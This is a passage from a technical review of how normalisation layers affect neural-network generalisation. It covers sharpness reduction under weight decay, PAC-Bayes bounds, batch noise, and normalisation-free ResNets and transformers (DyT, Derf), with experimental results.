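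"Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers: Sharpness Reduction" proves that gradient descent with weight decay tends to reduce the spherical sharpness S of a normalised network, which is the largest curvature of the loss after the weights are rescaled to unit norm. The argument starts from a limit on the size of a stable step. Near a minimum, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum, along a direction of curvature s, by 1 − ηs. If ηs is 1.5, the step overshoots but ends up half as far away. If ηs is above 2, each step ends up farther away. In a normalised network, the effective learning rate η_eff takes the place of η, so a minimum is stable only if η_eff is below 2/S.

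Weight decay pushes training up to that limit. Near a minimum the gradients are small and barely increase the weight norm, so decay shrinks the weights and the effective learning rate rises. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, it rises by 0.01% per step and doubles in about 7,000 steps. Eventually it reaches the edge of stability, 2/S.

### The drift along the valley floor

A two-variable example shows why training then moves towards flatter minima. Take the loss

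$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(1+y^2)\,x^2 .$$

Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, so the minima form a valley floor along y. The curvature across the valley is 1 + y², so the floor is flattest at y = 0. If training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 1, where the curvature is 2, a learning rate of 1 is exactly at the edge of stability, and one step takes x from 0.1 to −0.1. The slope of the loss in y is yx² = 0.01, so the same step lowers y to 0.99. This slope has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so the oscillation in x doesn't cancel it.

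The curvature is now 1.98, slightly below the limit, and the oscillation starts to die out. With a fixed learning rate, the drift would soon stop. In a normalised network with weight decay, the drift continues because smaller oscillations produce smaller gradients, so the weights shrink again and the effective learning rate rises back to the edge of stability. If the oscillation becomes too large, the larger gradients make the weights grow, which lowers the effective learning rate.

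Lyu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the direction of the weights closely follows a path along the minima that keeps lowering the spherical sharpness. Their formula implies that this sharpness can fall by at most a factor of about 7.4 in 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 20,000 steps at the settings above. With half the weight decay, the same decrease takes twice as many steps.

The length of the weights matters here only through its effect on the step size, and its absolute value is irrelevant. In Li and Arora's matched runs, where a rising learning rate replaces weight decay, the weights grow exponentially but their direction follows the same path as with weight decay, so the sharpness does too. The account fails if the norm grows while the learning rate stays fixed, because the effective rate then only falls and training never returns to the edge of stability.

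The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent (every step uses all the training data), a smooth loss, a connected set of minima, and that all weights are scale-invariant. Than adds that the smoothing constant breaks exact scale invariance in practice.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

Lyu and colleagues trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, weight decay and full-batch steps. After about 680 steps, it fitted every training image and had a test accuracy of 69.1%. Over about the next 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. The training loss then spiked and recovered within a few hundred steps, and test accuracy climbed to 84.3%.

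Both weight decay and normalisation were necessary. Without weight decay, sharpness stopped changing once the loss was small, and test accuracy stayed at 66.4%. Without the normalisation layers, test accuracy was 56.8% when the network had fitted the training set, then drifted down to 56.3%.

These large effects occur long after the training error has reached zero, so they are effects on generalisation. But only 2.9 of the 15.2 points came during the steady decline that the theory describes. The rest followed the spike, and Lyu and colleagues note that such spikes may not always reduce sharpness. The proof also assumes that the network switches back and forth across the stability limit, but at realistic settings it didn't, because its loss is much less smooth than the theory requires.

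Another experiment, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, used learning rates of 0.00001, 0.001, 0.1 and 10, with the weight decay adjusted to keep the product of the two constant. The best test accuracies were 52.7%, 53.7%, 54.3% and 54.6%, and all four runs ended with nearly the same spherical sharpness. If the gradients on the unit sphere are similar, the equilibrium formula implies that the weight norms in the first and last runs would differ by a factor of about 1,000 at equilibrium. Changing the weight decay alone had a larger effect on accuracy. Raising it from zero to 0.0005 increased the best accuracy from 48.9% to 55.1%.

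### The norm comes back in

In one case, the flattest solution is also the one with the smallest effective norm. Lyu and colleagues analyse linear regression with more unknowns than data points and a batch normalisation layer on the output, with the scale γ and shift β fixed. Many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Write ŵ for the weights after folding the normalisation into them. At any exact fit, the spherical sharpness works out to

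$$S = C\,\|\hat w\|^2,$$

where C depends only on the data. Lowering the sharpness is therefore the same as shortening ŵ, and training ends at the shortest exact fit. In their experiment with 40 unknowns and 20 data points, the training loss first fell to about 10⁻¹⁴ with a test loss of 0.26. The test loss then dropped to 0.16 as training drifted towards the flattest solution.

This is the solution that someone who favours small norms would choose, and training reaches it without any pressure on the raw norm. Training with infinitely small steps could end at any exact fit, so the preference for this one comes from the finite step size. The example suggests that the two explanations are less opposed than they look, although nobody has shown that sharpness and effective norm coincide in deep networks.

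A second simple problem suggests that flatness can also favour low rank, another kind of simplicity. The task was to fill in a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 800 of its entries, using a model with batch normalisation that could represent any rank. The test loss fell from 1.12 to 0.013 as the sharpness dropped and the solution approached low rank. Lyu and colleagues leave open why flatness favours low rank in this problem.

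### The sharpness bound and its limits

Lyu and colleagues also give a PAC-Bayes bound. Let θ be the weights rescaled to length one, D their number, and ε random noise with a typical length of σ, where σ is at most ½. If no loss exceeds ℓ_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\text{test loss}(\theta+\varepsilon)\big]\le\text{training loss}(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}S+O(\sigma^3)+\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{D/\sigma^2+2\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}} .$$

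A flatter minimum makes the second term smaller. One objection, from Than, is that the left side is a smoothed test loss, averaged over noisy copies of the network. Shrinking the noise to approach the real network makes the last term grow without bound, and halving σ takes four times as many examples to compensate. Lyu and colleagues get around this by assuming that noise doesn't lower the test loss on average, which is a common assumption and fairly plausible near a good solution, but not guaranteed. Than also objects that the bound doesn't show any cumulative benefit from many normalisation layers.

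The size of the last term seems a worse problem. Since σ is at most ½, the term is at least 2ℓ_max√(D/n), which exceeds the largest possible loss when D is more than n/4, or 12,500 weights for 50,000 training examples. For a network with 1.65 million weights, the term is at least 11 times the largest possible loss, no matter how flat the minimum is. The bound shows the direction in which sharpness should affect test error, but it can't explain the test error of any network in these experiments.

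In the measurements described earlier, Jiang and colleagues found that a form of sharpness ranked networks better than any norm did, though far from perfectly. The PAC-Bayes measures that Zhang and Louis tested, which depend on how much noise the weights tolerate, did worse. They failed in the matched runs, a test that spherical sharpness would pass by construction, and the basic version hardly distinguished easy datasets from hard ones. Flatness may well help compare solutions to one problem, but it doesn't appear to predict test error across problems or training recipes.

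### Noise from the batch

Because batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, the same image gets slightly different activations each time it appears. Luo and colleagues (2019) separate the layer's effect into population normalisation, which uses the mean and spread over all the data, and a penalty on the learned scale γ.

A rough calculation shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose the activations of a unit are normally distributed and the batch has M independent examples. The batch mean misses the true mean by a random amount with variance σ²/M, and the batch spread has a relative error with variance of about 1/(2M). After normalisation and scaling, the two errors add noise to the unit's output with an average variance of about

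$$\frac{3\gamma^2}{2M}.$$

Noise in an output raises the average loss by half the variance of the noise times the curvature of the loss with respect to that output. If we ignore small systematic shifts, the average loss is therefore the loss under population normalisation plus a term proportional to γ²/M. With γ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 for a batch size of M = 32 and 0.04 for M = 1,024. The noise is smaller in a convolutional layer, because each image contributes many pixels.

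The raw norm does not affect this, because it cancels out of the noise as it does from the normalised activations. However, the scale γ does appear in the folded weights, so the penalty limits the effective norm and the activation length that Dauphin and Cubuk found to matter. The noise account is therefore an alternative only to explanations based on the raw norm.

*Characterizing Signal Propagation to Close the Performance Gap in Unnormalized ResNets* (Brock, De and Smith, 2021) provides some of the best evidence that batch normalisation regularises. Its residual networks had no normalisation layers and trained well on ImageNet. Without extra regularisation, they were more accurate than batch-normalised networks on the training images but less accurate on test images. Brock and colleagues then added dropout and stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. The table gives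 the test accuracy of their 288-layer networks. SkipInit, like the Fixup method that Dauphin and Cubuk used, starts each residual branch at an output of zero.

| 288-layer ResNet on ImageNet | No extra regularisation | Dropout and stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Brock and colleagues' network | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| SkipInit | 76.3% | 78.7% |
| Fixup | 76.2% | 78.4% |

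The extra regularisation improved the networks without normalisation at least twice as much as the batch-normalised one, as you would expect if batch normalisation already provided some regularisation. The 78.1% covers only three of five runs, because the other two collapsed.

Too much batch noise lowers accuracy. When Brock and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs, the batch-normalised version reached 70.9% accuracy with batches of 1,024, 65.7% with batches of 8 and 55.7% with batches of 4. Their own version stayed between 69.6% and 69.9%, so small batches alone didn't cause the drop. Moderate batch noise might still help, but the theory of Luo and colleagues doesn't establish how much, because according to Than it covers only a single-layer network.

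Noise in the batch statistics can't explain the benefits of layer normalisation, group normalisation or RMSNorm, which normalise each example independently. It also can't explain the results of Lyu and colleagues, who used every image at every step and calculated the batch statistics over groups of 1,000 images. This leaves very little noise, yet removing normalisation lowered test accuracy by more than 27 percentage points.

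### Larger learning rates and a smoother loss

Bjorck and colleagues (2018) argue that batch normalisation helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. In a residual network, if each block's output has the same variance as its input, the variance of the running total doubles with every block and reaches 65,536 times its starting value after 16 blocks. Activations that large produce huge gradients, and training diverges unless the learning rate is tiny. With batch normalisation at the start of each block, every block adds a variance of roughly 1, so the variance after 16 blocks is about 17.

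The 2018 paper *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* gives a related reason. Its single-layer result, described earlier, means the loss changes less abruptly, so a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. Than extends this to many layers and concludes that normalisation could exponentially reduce the number of steps some algorithms need to reach a point with almost no gradient. That conclusion uses the same product of norms and spreads as the Lipschitz argument, so the split between norms and spreads is just as arbitrary.

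All of this concerns optimisation. A smoother loss explains why training reaches a low training error quickly, or at all, but many solutions have zero training error and smoothness doesn't select among them. Testing for a separate effect on generalisation requires comparing networks that fit the training data equally well. Zhang and colleagues compared such networks on CIFAR-10, and those with batch normalisation still generalised better, so something other than a better fit must account for the difference.

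The learning rate is a good candidate explanation, because training with larger steps can't settle in minima that are too sharp, and in ordinary training larger steps also add more random noise. Wei and Ma's results on CIFAR-10 fit this well, since lowering the learning rate removed about 70% of the batch-normalised network's advantage over the one without normalisation.

The ImageNet experiments of Brock and colleagues are consistent with this. Fixup and SkipInit were stable only at half the learning rate of the other networks, and they had lower test accuracy. Halving the rate also stopped the collapses in Brock and colleagues' own 288-layer network but lowered its test accuracy. These comparisons change more than the learning rate, so they are suggestive at best.

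This account tolerates large weights, as long as weight decay or a rising learning rate keeps the effective learning rate from falling.

### Residual networks without normalisation

If normalisation were essential to good generalisation, networks without it should do worse however well researchers tuned them. Brock and colleagues replaced it with two fixed rules. The first keeps the activations at a known size. Block l, with residual branch f_l, computes

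$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\alpha\,f_l\!\left(x_l/\beta_l\right),$$

where α is a constant, 0.2 in their ImageNet runs, and β_l is the standard deviation that x_l should have at the start of training. No measurement is necessary, because each block adds α² to the variance.

The second rule applies to the weights. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit whose incoming weights don't average exactly zero produces outputs that are shifted in the same direction for every input, and the shift grows with depth. Brock and colleagues therefore subtract the mean from each unit's weights and rescale them:

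$$\hat w_j = g\,\frac{w_j-\bar w}{s_w\sqrt N},$$

where w̄ and s_w are the mean and spread of the unit's N weights and g is about 1.71 for ReLU. They call this scaled weight standardisation. The rescaled weights always have length g, so it is a form of weight normalisation with centring, and the raw weights are scale-invariant again. In practice they also let each unit learn a gain, which frees the length.

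Before Brock and colleagues added other regularisation, their networks behaved like the weight-normalised ones on ImageNet, with a better fit but worse test accuracy.

The recipe doesn't work equally well on every network. On EfficientNet-B0, an image network tuned with batch normalisation, it reached 73.5% accuracy, 3.2 points below the normalised version. Brock and colleagues suspect that weight standardisation is too strict for convolutions that process one channel at a time. With RegNet, a different family of networks, their accuracy was slightly below EfficientNet's. Some strong data augmentation methods also made their networks unstable. Adding a single batch normalisation layer after the first convolution made them stable but didn't raise test accuracy.

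### Transformers without normalisation

For transformers, the replacement is simpler. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of trained layer normalisation layers against their inputs and found S-shaped curves in the deeper layers. About 99% of the activations lay in the nearly straight middle, and the layers squashed the few extreme ones. They replaced each layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which acts on every activation separately:

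$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where α is a single learned number per layer. It computes no mean or spread, though during training α came to track one over the spread of the layer's inputs.

On ImageNet, a base-size vision transformer reached 82.5% accuracy with DyT and 82.3% with layer normalisation, and the large version reached 83.6% and 83.1%. Zhu and colleagues also trained LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. At all four sizes, the DyT and RMSNorm versions had the same average score on 15 tasks, and their training losses differed by at most 0.01.

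Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function and chose the error function erf, another S-shaped curve, with a learned shift. They call the layer Derf. To separate fit from generalisation, they also measured the loss on the training set after training, with random regularisation and data augmentation switched off.

| Model | Training loss, normalised | Training loss, Derf | Held-out result, normalised | Held-out result, Derf |
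|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, base | 0.2623 | 0.2681 | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, large | 0.2034 | 0.2066 | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (speech), base | 1.8509 | 1.8821 | loss 1.95 | loss 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (speech), large | 1.8241 | 1.8563 | loss 1.92 | loss 1.90 |
| GPT-2 (language) | 2.9478 | 2.9702 | loss 2.94 | loss 2.94 |

The normalised networks fitted the training data better in every row but never did better on held-out data. For the speech models, the gap between training and held-out loss was about 0.10 with layer normalisation and 0.05 with Derf. Layer normalisation improved the fit and widened the generalisation gap in these transformers, the reverse of what batch normalisation did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

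Chen and colleagues suggest that Derf overfits less because it has only a few learned parameters and can't adapt to each input's statistics, but they don't test this directly. Another possible explanation is that γ tanh(αx) magnifies a change in its input by at most a factor of |γα|, whereas layer normalisation can magnify changes hundreds of times when the activations hardly vary. This would fit explanations based on the Lipschitz constant, but nobody has shown that it causes the smaller generalisation gap.

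### What the replacements leave standing

Several explanations depend on conditions that DyT and Derf don't meet. Neither uses batch statistics, so batch noise can't explain how well transformers with these layers generalise. They also don't cancel the scale of the weights before them, so scaling up those weights changes the output. As a result, the gradient is no longer perpendicular to the weights, and the proof that training lowers spherical sharpness doesn't apply. Training may still lead to flat minima for other reasons, since the limit on stable step sizes holds for any network.

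Some control over the size of the activations does seem necessary. When Zhu and colleagues replaced tanh with the identity and kept only the learned α, their base-size vision transformer reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged. But crude control is enough. Chen and colleagues matched layer normalisation's 82.3% accuracy by applying a learned scale and shift and then clipping activations to a fixed range.

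Limiting the spectral norms of the weights can replace layer normalisation, but transformers can generalise as well without such a limit. Zhu and colleagues compared several methods after a simple search over learning rates. σReparam, which controls the spectral norm of each weight matrix throughout training, reached 82.5% accuracy on the base-size vision transformer and 83.0% on the large one, against 82.3% and 83.1% for layer normalisation. DyT, which puts no limit on the weights, reached 82.8% and 83.6%.

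The evidence is weaker for convolutional networks. In preliminary experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that DyT struggled to replace batch normalisation in classic networks such as ResNets, although it matched layer normalisation in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Brock and colleagues showed that ResNets can do without batch normalisation, but only with a redesigned block, standardised weights and extra regularisation.
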